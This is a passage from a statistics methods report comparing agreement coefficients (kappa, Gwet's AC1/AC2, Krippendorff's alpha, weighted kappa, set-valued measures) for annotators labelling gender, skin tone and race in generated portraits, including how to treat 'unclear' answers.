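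In Vach and Gerke's hardest case for AC1, adapted here to portraits, two annotators each label 90 of 100 portraits "man" and 10 "woman", but never choose "woman" for the same portrait. The annotators agree on 80 portraits, the fewest possible with those shares. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. Vach and Gerke also dismiss Gwet's evidence that AC1 is less biased than kappa, because Gwet measured bias against a true value defined within AC1's own framework. They describe the pressure on researchers to switch coefficients as "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules".

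Menzner and Leidner simulated annotators who ignored the items and drew each yes-or-no label at random, all with the same probability of "yes". When that probability was 20% or 80%, AC1 averaged 0.53 and Brennan–Prediger 0.36, while the coefficient with pooled shares, which works like Fleiss' kappa, stayed near 0. When the probability was 50%, all three were near 0. Menzner and Leidner don't count this against AC1, because zero means something different under each chance model.

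The result is harder to justify when the sample is more skewed. Two annotators who each answer "woman" for a random 5% of portraits, without looking at any of them, will agree 90.5% of the time. Their AC1 is 0.895, slightly higher than the 0.885 for two careful annotators labelling the engineers. The formula can't correct for this much chance agreement because, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes, AC1's expected agreement never exceeds 0.5, even if some raters answer completely at random.

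Annotators generally do look at the faces, so Gwet's account of easy and hard cases describes their work better than the assumption that every label is independent of the portrait. But researchers calculate a reliability coefficient to test whether the labels depend on the portraits, and with a skewed sample AC1 largely assumes that they do. If very few of the labels are "woman", an AC1 of 0.89 is weak evidence that those few are reliable. Kappa is a poor measure of the annotators' skill unless the reader also knows the prevalence, because a value of 0.45 could come from careful annotators with a skewed sample or careless ones with a balanced sample.

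Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 could have a separate role with its own scale, but they reject interpreting it on the scale that Landis and Koch devised for kappa, which turns numbers into words from "slight" to "almost perfect". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a review for radiologists, also advises against this. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), a study of psychiatric diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote, applied the kappa scale to AC1, and according to Vach and Gerke many researchers followed. On this scale, agreement on the labels for the engineers would be "moderate" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

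### Two papers in which the coefficients diverge

Researchers still often treat a high AC1 as correcting a misleading kappa. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find and summarise Reddit posts about harms from AI. Two annotators judged whether each of 100 summaries was factual and whether it was complete. They separately judged whether each of 100 posts was about an AI harm.

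| Judgement | Observed agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the summary factual? | 92% | 0.292 | 0.910 |
| Is the summary complete? | 93% | 0.190 | 0.923 |
| Is the post about an AI harm? | 90% | 0.783 | 0.815 |

Rowe and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the prevalence paradox, since the annotators accepted nearly all the summaries. They conclude from AC1 and the raw agreement that reliability was consistently strong. The third judgement has the lowest observed agreement but by far the highest kappa. For that judgement, the researchers chose 50 posts that the model had flagged as harms and 50 that it had not, so both answers were common.

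The published figures imply that both annotators rejected the same 2 summaries as not factual and disagreed about another 8, with one annotator rejecting 5 of these and the other 3. When judging completeness, they both rejected 1 summary and disagreed about 7. They agreed very well that most summaries were sound, which is what Rowe and colleagues mainly needed to know, but poorly about which ones were faulty. The AC1 of 0.910 alone doesn't show this poor agreement.

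Kappa is also imprecise here because there are so few rejections. If one annotator had changed a single answer to agree with the other that a summary was not factual, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to about 0.42, but AC1 only from 0.91 to 0.92. This stability is an advantage of AC1, and Menzner and Leidner cite simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. But AC1 is stable here because it depends so little on the rare answer. If the rare answer is the one of interest, measuring agreement on it still requires more examples.

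The divergence is even wider in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues, 2026), which rates AI models for satellite imagery. Two raters checked whether 14 of the models came with the code and data needed to reproduce their published results. They agreed on 13, which gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.000 and an AC1 of 0.923. A kappa of exactly 0 with a single disagreement means that one rater answered "yes" for all 14 models and the other answered "no" once. Young and colleagues write that AC1 "better reflects true agreement" in such cases. AC1 does reflect how often the raters agreed, but so does the raw count of 13 out of 14. These ratings can't show whether the two raters would recognise a model that lacked the code and data, because they never agreed that they had found one.

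### Reporting agreement when one category is rare

A team could report either 0.45 or 0.89 for the engineers from the same labels, so it should name its main coefficient before seeing the results. Menzner and Leidner also recommend reporting at least one coefficient with a different chance model as a sensitivity check. If the two coefficients are far apart, the category shares are usually the reason.

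The most useful figure to report alongside kappa is agreement for each category, meaning how often a second annotator repeats the first one's label. In the original set of 100 portraits, it was 93% for "man" and 87% for "woman". After the 20 unanimous "woman" portraits were changed to unanimous "man" portraits, it was 94% for "man" and only 33% for "woman". These figures help explain why kappa dropped, since the 15 remaining "woman" labels all belong to portraits on which the annotators disagreed.

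Menzner and Leidner suggest also reporting the lowest agreement possible given how often each annotator uses each label. If two annotators each label 9.5% of the engineers "woman", they must agree on at least 81% of the portraits, even if they never choose "woman" for the same one. AC1 therefore can't fall below 0.77, and the careful annotators' AC1 of 0.885 is only halfway between that minimum and perfect agreement.

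A team can also avoid the problem by measuring reliability on a sample with equal numbers of each category. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, a teaching page hosted by the University at Buffalo, recommends this for reliability studies whose planners can influence the mix. In the 5% model, a balanced sample gives a kappa of 0.81 and tests the annotators on many more portraits of women.

It is hard to choose a balanced sample of portraits before anyone has labelled them reliably. With an image generator, the team can request equal numbers of "a woman engineer" and "a man engineer", but those portraits may be easier to read than ones from the plain prompt "an engineer". Alternatively, one person can provisionally label the real sample, and the team can draw half its portraits from those labelled "woman" and half from those labelled "man". If that person misreads 5% of faces and 5% of the engineers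 are women, half the portraits labelled "woman" will show men, so only a quarter of the new sample will be women. Two new annotators with the same error rate would then get a kappa of 0.76. The first labeller can't be one of them, because that person's labels determined which portraits went into the sample.

The team should state that it balanced the sample, because a reader could otherwise take 0.81 as the reliability of the labels in the audit. The 0.81 measures how well the annotators distinguish women from men when both are common. For the engineers, the same error rate gives a kappa of 0.45, or lower if women engineers are harder to recognise than the women in the balanced sample.

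## How to count "unclear" answers

So far, this report has counted "unclear" as a third category for the 100 portraits. Depending on how a team handles the 19 "unclear" answers, it can report agreement from 0.71 to 0.92 for the same labels, a wider range than the choice between Fleiss' kappa and AC1 produced. To choose among these figures, the team has to decide whether "unclear" was the right answer or was given in place of another one.

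### Why annotators abstain

An annotator may answer "unclear" because she sees no cues, for example when a generated surgeon wears a mask, cap and gown. She may see the face well but find its appearance ambiguous. She may have a definite impression, such as that the person looks non-binary or mixed-race, but find no matching category on the form. Or she may be unwilling to guess, because she objects to labelling strangers or doubts her judgement of faces from another part of the world.

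"Unclear" is the right answer when there is no cue or the appearance is ambiguous, and a second careful annotator should give it too. When no category fits what the annotator perceives, the form can't record that perception, and the team needs a better form. An annotator who is unwilling to guess may well have "man" or "woman" in mind, and this is the only one of the three cases in which "unclear" hides a label that the team could have collected.

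A blank differs from an "unclear" answer. Moons and Vandervieren distinguish ratings that a study lost by accident from ratings that it never planned to collect. If a platform sends each portrait to three of its fifty workers, the other 47 have not abstained, and their missing labels carry no information about the portrait. *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* (Baccini, Barabesi and De Nicolao, 2018) reanalyses Italian research assessments that contain both non-answers and blanks. The assessment agency's algorithm gave an article no score if its citation count and its journal's standing conflicted, so the missing score carries information about the article. In one of the agency's two experiments, some reviewers left blanks by refusing to review the articles they received, possibly for reasons unrelated to the articles.

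Sometimes an annotator abstains even though a correct label clearly exists. In *Sports and Women's Sports* (2025), a study of gender bias in generated text about Olympic results, annotators marked under 1% of the texts "Cannot Annotate" because of limits in the annotation tool. The researchers reviewed those texts and entered the correct data by hand, which would not be possible for a generated face that looks androgynous.

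Separate answer options help distinguish the reasons for an "unclear" answer. In *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, annotators first decide whether a comment refers to gender. They can answer "unsure" only if it does, and the answer means that the comment's stance on gender can't be determined with confidence. A portrait study could offer "not enough visible", "visible but ambiguous", "none of these fits" and "prefer not to judge". With only 19 abstentions, each of these answers would be too rare for a useful agreement figure of its own. The team could merge them for the main analysis and still have the separate reasons on record, which a single "unclear" option wouldn't provide.

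### The portraits recalculated

If the team treats every "unclear" as a missing label, the UUM and UUU portraits have fewer than two labels, so the alpha calculation excludes them. Of the 98 remaining portraits, 84 have three labels and 14 have two. This makes 280 labels, 205 of them "man" and 75 "woman".

The next step is to count the mismatches between "man" and "woman". Each of the four portraits labelled MMW or MWW adds 1 to the M–W cell of the coincidence table, as before. The two MWU portraits now have only two labels each, so each pair has a weight of 1/(2 − 1) = 1 where it used to have one half, and these portraits also add 1 each. The total is 6:

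α = 1 − 279 × 6 / (205 × 75) = 1 − 1,674 / 15,375 = 0.891

A stricter rule keeps only the 84 portraits with three substantive labels. Annotators were unanimous on 80 of them and split two to one on the other four, so observed agreement is (80 + 4/3) / 84 = 0.968. Of the 252 labels, 187 are "man" and 65 are "woman", so expected agreement is 0.617 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.917.

The team could also treat "unclear" as lying halfway between the two genders. Alpha allows this, and *Sparse Probability of Agreement* (2022) writes its formula with the distance between categories as a separate term. If "man" and "woman" are 1 apart and "unclear" is 0.5 from each, the 20 mismatches in the original coincidence table (5 M–W, 10 M–U and 5 W–U) count as 12.5:

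α = 1 − 299 × 12.5 / (206 × 75 + 0.5 × 206 × 19 + 0.5 × 75 × 19) = 0.794

Alpha depends on the distance assigned between "unclear" and each gender, as well as on the annotators. If that distance were only a quarter of the distance between the genders, alpha would be 0.844.

Finally, the team can ignore gender and ask only whether annotators abstained on the same portraits. There are now two categories, "unclear" with 19 labels and "named a gender" with 281. All three annotators named a gender for 84 portraits and all three abstained on one, so 85 portraits have full agreement. The other 15 have one matching pair out of three:

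Aₒ = (85 + 15/3) / 100 = 0.900

Aₑ = (19/300)² + (281/300)² = 0.8814

κ = (0.9000 − 0.8814) / (1 − 0.8814) = 0.157

AC1 has an expected agreement of only 0.119 here and a value of 0.887.

| Treatment of "unclear" | Coefficient | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Third category | Alpha 0.712 | Would another annotator give the same answer, including "unclear"? |
| Half a disagreement | Alpha 0.794 | The same, if abstaining is half as bad as naming the other gender |
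| Missing | Alpha 0.891 | When two annotators both name a gender, do they name the same one? |
| Portrait removed | Fleiss' kappa 0.917 | The same, for portraits on which nobody abstained |
| Abstained or not | Fleiss' kappa 0.157, AC1 0.887 | Do annotators abstain on the same portraits? |

A gap like the one between 0.157 and 0.887 is usual when a category is rare. The 21% chance that a second annotator repeats an "unclear" is more informative. It is above the roughly 6% expected if abstentions fell on portraits at random, but most abstentions were still not shared. In 14 of the 19 cases, both of the other annotators named a gender. The annotators who abstained may have been more cautious than the others, and counting abstentions per annotator would help to show whether they were.

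The team could also merge "unclear" with "man", so that the labels record only whether annotators saw a woman. Fleiss' kappa is then 0.822. Kennedy, Fonner and colleagues (2019) did something similar in *The Evidence Project risk of bias tool*, where two raters judged the rigour of 125 studies. Kappa for whether a study assigned people to groups at random was 0.78 when "not applicable" counted as "no" and 0.56 when it was a separate category. Keeping "not applicable" and "not reported" separate also lowered kappa on three other questions, by 0.09 to 0.12. Merging made sense there because a study gets credit only for a "yes". That reason doesn't apply to a portrait study, where merging would count every "unclear" face as a man.

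How researchers treat "unclear" answers doesn't always affect alpha. In *An investigation into the avoidability of adverse drug reactions*, Danjuma, Al Shokri and colleagues (2020) had four clinicians judge 44 cases with each of two tools. The clinicians answered "unassessable" in 7.4% of judgements with the first tool and 5.1% with the second. Alpha was 0.64 with the first and 0.39 with the second, and neither value changed when the researchers treated those answers as missing. The portraits have a similar abstention rate, 6.3%, but alpha rises by 0.18. Researchers therefore have to calculate alpha both ways, even when few answers are "unclear".

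### Hard items can disappear from alpha

Alpha handles missing labels by "simply omitting those cases" when counting pairs, according to *Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of language models used as judges. This is harmless if labels are missing for reasons unrelated to an item's difficulty, but annotators tend to abstain on hard items, so the remaining agreement comes mostly from easy ones.

Annotators may have abstained more often on harder faces. On the 14 portraits where exactly one annotator abstained, the other two disagreed about gender twice, or 14% of the time. On the 84 portraits without an abstention, pairs of annotators disagreed 3% of the time. Fourteen portraits are too few to be sure of the difference.

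A team can even raise alpha by telling annotators to be more careful. Suppose the annotator in the minority had answered "unclear" on each of the four portraits labelled MMW or MWW, and all other answers stayed the same. Abstentions would rise from 19 to 23. Alpha would rise from 0.891 to 0.963 with "unclear" treated as missing, but only from 0.712 to 0.717 with "unclear" treated as a category, because each of the four new "unclear" answers would still count as a disagreement with the other two annotators.

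In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged whether answers to medical questions were correct, and could abstain if they lacked the expertise. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Abstention rates also varied widely among physicians, with the middle half ranging from about 7% to 41% on the hardest questions. The study's mean kappa of 0.612 covers only pairs in which neither physician abstained, so it gives hard questions less weight than easy ones. Readers can see this because the study reports abstention rates separately.

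They also had nine language models judge the same answers, and seven abstained in at most 0.51% of cases. Automatic face labellers can create a similar imbalance. DeepFace, as Gupta and Brown used it, couldn't abstain. If a team checks such a program only against images that people labelled with a gender, it learns nothing about the program's labels for faces whose gender people couldn't tell.

In a small sample, a single unit can noticeably change Krippendorff's alpha. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) reanalyses an example of Krippendorff's in which four coders labelled twelve units. Alpha is 0.743 for the full data but rises above 0.8 when one influential unit is left out.

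### What simulations of missing ratings show

Researchers seldom justify how they treat missing ratings. *Comparison studies on agreement coefficients with emphasis on missing data* (de Raadt, 2020) describes a search that found 20 studies with missing ratings. Fourteen of them used listwise deletion, which drops every item that lacks a rating, and none explained why.

De Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2019) tested that practice in *Kappa Coefficients for Missing Data*. They began with complete tables for two raters and 100 items, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.80 or 0.40. They then erased between 5% and 30% of the ratings, either for both raters or for only one, and created 10,000 data sets for each condition. In some conditions every rating was equally likely to disappear, and in others only ratings in one category could. For each data set they calculated three versions of kappa and compared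 them with the value for the complete table:

- Listwise deletion kappa uses only items that both raters rated.
- Gwet's kappa also uses items with one rating, but only to estimate the category shares.
- Regular category kappa treats "missing" as one more category.

Regular category kappa was too low in every condition. In a two-category table with a true kappa of 0.80, it was 0.24 too low when each rater lost 10% of ratings at random, and 0.51 too low when each lost 30%. This happens because it counts every item with exactly one missing rating as a disagreement. When each rater loses 10% of ratings, that is about 18% of items (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The other two versions had almost no bias when ratings disappeared at random. When only one category's ratings could disappear, their errors in the two-category tables were at most about 0.06. De Raadt and colleagues recommend listwise deletion because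 it is easier to calculate than Gwet's version. They also warn that the 2012 and 2014 editions of Gwet's handbook print a faulty formula for his version that often gives values much too high. Gwet later corrected the formula online.

Although this advice would seem to favour 0.917 over 0.712 for the portraits, De Raadt and colleagues' result doesn't establish how to count "unclear" when that is the right answer. Their simulations measure bias against the kappa of the complete data, which is known because the researchers made each blank by erasing a rating. An annotator who can't see a surgeon's face behind a mask has no such rating, so there is no complete data to compare her answers with. If "unclear" is right, two annotators who both give it agree, and one who answers "man" disagrees with them. The result does apply to lost forms and to annotators who had a gender in mind but were unwilling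 to give it.

Even for hidden labels, the result depends on which ones are hidden. In these simulations, a rating's chance of going missing depended at most on its category, never on how hard the item was. *Weighted Kappa for Interobserver Agreement and Missing Data* (Warrens, de Raadt and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the way annotators abstain. It studied ordered categories, which would include age bands, and used a kappa that penalises distant disagreements more than near ones. It simulated 5,000 data sets for each condition. In some conditions, half the items had high agreement and lost few ratings, while the other half had lower agreement and lost three times as many.

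A rough calculation shows how deleting "unclear" answers can raise kappa in such a case. Suppose kappa is 1.0 for the easy half of the items and 0.60 for the hard half, and raters use each category at the same rate in both halves, so kappa is 0.80 overall. If each rater independently loses 15% of the easy ratings and 45% of the hard ones, both ratings remain for 72% of the easy items but only 30% of the hard ones. Easy items then make up about 70% of the remaining sample, and kappa rises to about 0.88.

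Warrens and colleagues found the least bias in those conditions with predictive mean matching, which fills each gap with a real rating from an item with a similar predicted value and repeats the process to reflect the uncertainty. Its predictions could use the variable that separated the easy half from the hard half. A portrait study might use the size or sharpness of the face in the same way. The method makes sense for an annotator who fell ill halfway through the job, but it would produce a baseless age for a face that the annotator couldn't see. Warrens and colleagues also mention raters who leave an item blank because no category seems appropriate. Filling that blank with an existing category can't recover what the rater saw.

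### What happens when annotators have to choose

A team can avoid missing labels by removing "unclear" from the form. Every portrait then gets three substantive labels, but kappa depends on how the doubtful annotators guess. Here is what Fleiss' kappa would be if the 19 "unclear" answers became guesses and the other 281 stayed the same:

| How the doubtful annotators guess | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
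| As the other annotators answered, where possible | 0.90 |
| Always "man" | 0.82 |
| By tossing a coin | about 0.78 |
| Against the other annotators, where possible | about 0.68 |

All four values are below the 0.917 from listwise deletion. The coin-toss value is close to the 0.794 from counting "unclear" as half a disagreement, because someone who tosses a coin will contradict a definite "man" or "woman" half the time. A team could justify the choice of one half this way, but only if it believes its annotators were close to fifty-fifty on these faces.

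Guesses may also agree for reasons other than luck. *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (2024) describes a model in which chance agreement can occur only when at least one rater is uncertain. But if all annotators call short-haired people men when in doubt, they will agree because they share a rule, and their forced labels will be reliable without showing that anyone was in doubt.

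In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study this loss of information in ratings of AI-generated text. They compare forced choice with a form on which raters tick every answer they find reasonable. If a rater finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable, forced choice records only one of them. They prove that nobody can then tell from the forced answers how many raters accepted both, even if no rater makes a mistake. Adding "maybe" solves the problem if raters always choose it when they find both answers reasonable. In simulations of choosing an automated judge, one rating per item with such an option worked as well as three without it.

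Forced choice also gave lower estimates of how common a property was than the tick-all form, partly because the tick-all form counts a rater who accepts both answers towards the property. Similarly, if a rater could read a face as either a man or a woman, a tick-all form would count it towards "woman", while a forced choice might record only "man". The paper's final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models. Judges selected using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected using tick-all ratings.

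Guerdan and colleagues also show the problem with merging an abstention with a substantive label. Their set of online comments combined "Not Toxic" and "Hard to Say" into a single answer, so they had to assume how many of the people behind that answer would also have accepted "Toxic". They tried shares from 0 to 40%. Of the five models they compared, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the decisions most consistent with the human ratings when the assumed share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small did when it was 30% or more. They would have had to assume less if the two answers had been kept separate.

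These studies concern text, and "maybe" is narrower than "unclear", which can also mean that there was nothing to see. The argument still supports keeping an abstention option for perceived identity, with separate options for ambiguous faces and hidden ones. A team that also needs a complete set of labels can follow "unclear" with an optional question about which category the annotator would choose if pressed. The team can then calculate agreement with and without these guesses.

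### Three figures to report together

No single treatment of "unclear" covers everything a reader needs to know, so a study should report three figures. For the portraits they would be:

1. **Agreement with "unclear" as a category:** alpha is 0.712.
2. **Agreement among substantive labels:** alpha is 0.891, based on 98 of the 100 portraits.
3. **The abstention rate and agreement on abstaining:** 6.3% of labels are "unclear". Observed agreement on whether to abstain is 0.90, with a kappa of 0.157 and an AC1 of 0.887, and a second annotator repeats an "unclear" 21% of the time.

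These figures show that the annotators rarely disagreed about gender when they named one, but seldom answered "unclear" for the same portraits. Clearer instructions on when to answer "unclear" would probably help more than more training in labeling gender. If the annotators had all answered "unclear" for the same portraits, the images would be the more likely cause, and new instructions would change little.

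The number of items behind the second figure matters especially when abstentions are common. In the MIAP data, about 40% of the boxes have no substantive gender label, so even perfect agreement on the rest would leave much of the dataset undescribed. *GENDIS* separately reports 17 comments on which at least two annotators answered "unsure", and a portrait study can do the same for items such as UUM and UUU. It should also give the abstention rate for each occupation or group it compares, because dropping unclear portraits can change the measured share of women if those portraits are more common in one group than another.

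## Ordered and overlapping identity categories

Fleiss' kappa treats any two labels as either the same or different. That works for "woman" and "man", but skin tones and age bands are ordered, and a race question may let annotators choose more than one answer. If one annotator gives a face tone 4 on a ten-tone scale and another gives it tone 5, plain kappa counts a full disagreement, just as if the second had chosen tone 10. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Ordinal, Interval and Ratio Data* says that kappa "could dramatically understate" agreement on ordered categories for this reason.

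### One step apart on a ten-tone scale

The Monk Skin Tone Scale has ten tones, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). Suppose two annotators use it to label ten portraits:

| Portrait | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i | j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Second annotator | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

The two annotators agree on four portraits and differ by one step on six. Each annotator uses every tone once, so expected agreement is 0.1 and plain kappa is (0.4 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.333. Kappa would still be 0.333 if the second annotator had agreed about tones 4 to 7 but swapped 1 with 10, 2 with 9 and 3 with 8.

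Jacob Cohen's weighted kappa, from 1968, tells these two cases apart. It replaces "same or different" with a distance between labels:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed distance / average expected distance)

The expected distance is the average over all pairings of one annotator's labels with the other's, whichever portraits they belong to. With linear weights, the distance is the number of steps between two tones. With quadratic weights, it is that number squared. For the ten portraits:

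linear: 1 − 0.6 / 3.3 = 0.818

quadratic: 1 − 0.6 / 16.5 = 0.964

If the second annotator had made the three long swaps instead, the values would be −0.27 and −0.88.

Software usually implements the same idea as partial credit. The quadratic weight for tones k and l on a scale with q tones is 1 − (k − l)² / (q − 1)², so adjacent tones on the ten-tone Monk scale get 98.8% of the credit for an exact match. Two annotators who disagree about most of the portraits can therefore score 0.964. If a study depends on telling tone 4 from tone 5, the unweighted kappa of 0.333 is more informative.

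Quadratic weights usually give a higher value than linear weights. *The dependence of chance-corrected weighted agreement coefficients* (2022) cites a comparison of 20 published tables in which this was true of 19, and warns that researchers can choose lenient weights to inflate their results. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (2025) reports a linear weighted kappa of 0.75 for two people using the Monk scale in a clinic. That value would probably have been higher with quadratic weights.

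*A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability of multi-observer ordinal data* (2024) recommends linear weights for studies of how closely observers agree and quadratic weights for studies of reliability. In this literature, reliability usually means how well the ratings distinguish people despite the observers' errors. Quadratic weights suit reliability studies because the expected squared distance measures how much the tones vary. When two annotators have the same distribution of labels, it is exactly twice the variance of those labels.

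### Ordinal alpha and AC2

Krippendorff's alpha can also use the squared number of steps as its distance, and he calls this the interval version. His ordinal version counts the labels between two ranks, adds half the labels on each of those two ranks, and squares the total, so it doesn't assume that all steps are the same size. Two tones are far apart if many labels lie between them, and a tone that nobody used adds no distance. In Krippendorff's example with four coders and twelve units, alpha rises from 0.743 when the categories are treated as nominal to 0.815 when they are ordinal and 0.849 when they are interval. For the ten portraits, the ordinal and interval versions are both 0.965, because every tone has the same number of labels.

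The ordinal distance between tones 2 and 3 depends on who else is in the sample, which makes datasets harder to compare. Some software applies plain squared differences to ordinal data by default, so "ordinal alpha" in a paper may mean either version.

AC2 is the weighted form of Gwet's AC1, and AgreeStat describes it as counting certain disagreements as partial agreement. Its chance term is:

AC2: Aₑ = T × Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / [q(q − 1)]

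T is the sum of the weights for all q² pairs of categories, and observed agreement is the average weight of the pairs of labels. According to Real Statistics' *Gwet's AC2 Basic Concepts*, AC2 can handle missing labels and estimates chance agreement from every item with at least one label. For the ten portraits, AC2 with quadratic weights is 0.964, the same as weighted kappa, because the labels are evenly spread.

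The two coefficients separate when the sample is skewed. Suppose the generator had drawn only light-skinned people, and the annotators again agreed on four portraits and differed by one step on six:

| Portrait | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i | j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Second annotator | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

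| Coefficient | Tones 1 to 10 | Tones 2 to 4 only |
|---|---|---|
| Plain kappa | 0.333 | 0.032 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.818 | 0.189 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.964 | 0.388 |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.965 | 0.399 |
| AC2, quadratic weights | 0.964 | 0.984 |

This is the prevalence effect again. An error of one step is small when the tones range from 1 to 10 but large compared with the real differences among light-skinned faces. In a sample of light-skinned faces, weighted kappa and alpha therefore fall, while AC2 rises. *Weighted Chance-corrected Agreement Coefficients* (Gwet, 2019) gives a real example with six raters, in which quadratic weights produce an AC2 of 0.484 but a Fleiss' kappa of 0.251 and an alpha of 0.260.

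AC2 also depends on the number of points on the scale. If the team calculated it from only the three tones its annotators used, a one-step disagreement would earn 75% of full credit instead of 98.8%, and AC2 would drop from 0.984 to 0.605. Weighted kappa and alpha would not change. *Inter- and Intra-Rater Reliability of a Standardized Infrared Thermographic Cellulite Severity Classification System* (2026) reports AC2 both ways. Its raters used only the lowest three of five grades. The study calculated its main AC2 on the full scale, as planned in advance, and recalculated it on the three grades as a check.

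The choice of weights can matter more than the choice of coefficient. In a table from *Detection of grey zones in inter-rater agreement studies*, moving from linear to quadratic weights raises both Cohen's kappa (0.674 to 0.799) and AC2 (0.759 to 0.884) by 0.125, while replacing kappa with AC2 adds only 0.085. *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales* (2025) reports an even wider range of values for three annotators using the Monk scale. Weighted kappa is between 0.30 and 0.64 depending on the pair, alpha is 0.41, and Kendall's W is 0.85. Kendall's W compares only how annotators rank the people, so it can be perfect even if one annotator labels everyone two tones too dark.

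Because of these differences, the 2024 guide recommends reporting the distribution of labels and a measure in the scale's own units alongside any weighted coefficient. *Demographic bias in public remote photoplethysmography datasets* (2025), a study of video datasets for measuring pulse, used the average difference between two raters' Monk tones and the share of ratings within one step. In both invented samples, the average difference is 0.6 steps and every pair of labels is within one step, so the annotators were equally close in both.

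### "Unclear" has no place on the scale

Data files often store "unclear" as a number, such as 0 or 11 on a skin tone scale of 1 to 10. A weighted coefficient will treat that number as a tone, although an annotator who can't judge skin tone under a red stage light, for example, hasn't chosen one. If the code is 0, the coefficient gives nearly full credit when one annotator answers "unclear" and the other chooses the lightest tone, and no credit when the other chooses the darkest. Coding "unclear" as the midpoint, 5.5, doesn't solve the problem because it shifts the credit to medium tones.

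The simplest solution is to leave "unclear" out of the weighted coefficient and report abstentions separately, as with the gender labels. Alternatively, a custom distance in alpha could place "unclear" equally far from every tone, but researchers would have to justify the distance they chose.

In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023) counted a full disagreement whenever one annotator abstained and another assigned a label. They call the resulting disagreement rates pessimistic and suggest that such pairs could count for less than pairs of opposite labels. This weighting is easier to apply to the two skin-tone groups they used than to ten ordered tones.

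### How PHASE merged six skin types into two

*Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) describes PHASE, a set of crowdsourced labels for people in web photographs. Three workers assigned each person one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, where Type 1 is the lightest, or answered "unsure". Fleiss' kappa was only 0.24. Garcia and colleagues suggest that lighting and workers' perception of colour make neighbouring types hard to distinguish. When they merged Types 1 to 3 into "lighter" and Types 4 to 6 into "darker", kappa rose to 0.59.

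| | Six types | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| All three workers agree | 27.1% | 80.0% |
| At least two agree | 86.3% | 99.4% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.24 | 0.59 |

If every person had three labels, these figures imply that observed agreement rose from about 47% on the six types to 86% after the merger. About three quarters of the disagreements on the six types were therefore within the lighter group (Types 1 to 3) or the darker group (Types 4 to 6). The rest were between the two groups or involved "unsure". This fits the explanation about neighbouring types but doesn't prove it, because the merger also removes disagreements between types that aren't neighbours, such as Types 1 and 3.

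The merger reduced the share of people without a majority-vote label from 13.7% to 0.6%. It also gave Garcia and colleagues a kappa for the two groups they mostly compared afterwards. But two groups can't show whether a model works worse for people with Type 6 skin than for those with Type 4, or how many of the "lighter" people have Type 3 skin rather than Type 1. Merging also doesn't solve the problem of neighbouring types at the boundary, because Types 3 and 4 now count as a full disagreement while Types 1 and 3 count as identical.

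An ordinal coefficient on the six types would have avoided this. With quadratic weights, a pair of labels of Types 3 and 4 would get 96% of full credit, and a pair of Types 1 and 3 would get 84%. The coefficient would have shown whether the workers were mostly one step apart, which neither published kappa can show. Its value would probably have been higher than 0.24, but perhaps not very high, because 47.1% of the people are Type 2 and a narrow range of tones lowers weighted kappa.

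Anyone can still calculate it, because Garcia and colleagues released the individual answers. Fernández Llorca and colleagues merged the types before annotation, so their annotators saw only "light", "dark" and "unknown". They considered finer types unnecessary for their purpose and too complex to label accurately on people in street scenes. They may be right about small, blurry figures, but nobody can test this with their labels. If annotators can use the finer scale, it is better to collect the finer labels and merge them later.

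### When annotators can tick several races

Suppose a form lists seven races (Black, East Asian, Indian, Latino, Middle Eastern, Southeast Asian and White) and annotators may tick more than one. One annotator ticks {Black} and another ticks {Black, Latino}. There are four common ways to score this pair:

- **Exact match** requires identical sets, so the score is 0.
- **Jaccard** divides the number of races both annotators ticked by the number that either ticked, which gives 1/2.
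- **MASI**, which stands for "measuring agreement on set-valued items", multiplies Jaccard by 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has something the other lacks, and 0 if they share nothing. Here it is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.
- **Hamming** agreement is the share of boxes that both annotators treated the same way, ticked or unticked. They differ only on "Latino", so it is 6/7.

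| Pair of answers | Exact match | Jaccard | MASI | Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {Black}, {Black, Latino} | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 6/7 |
| {Black, White}, {Black, Latino} | 0 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 5/7 |
| {Black}, {Latino} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5/7 |

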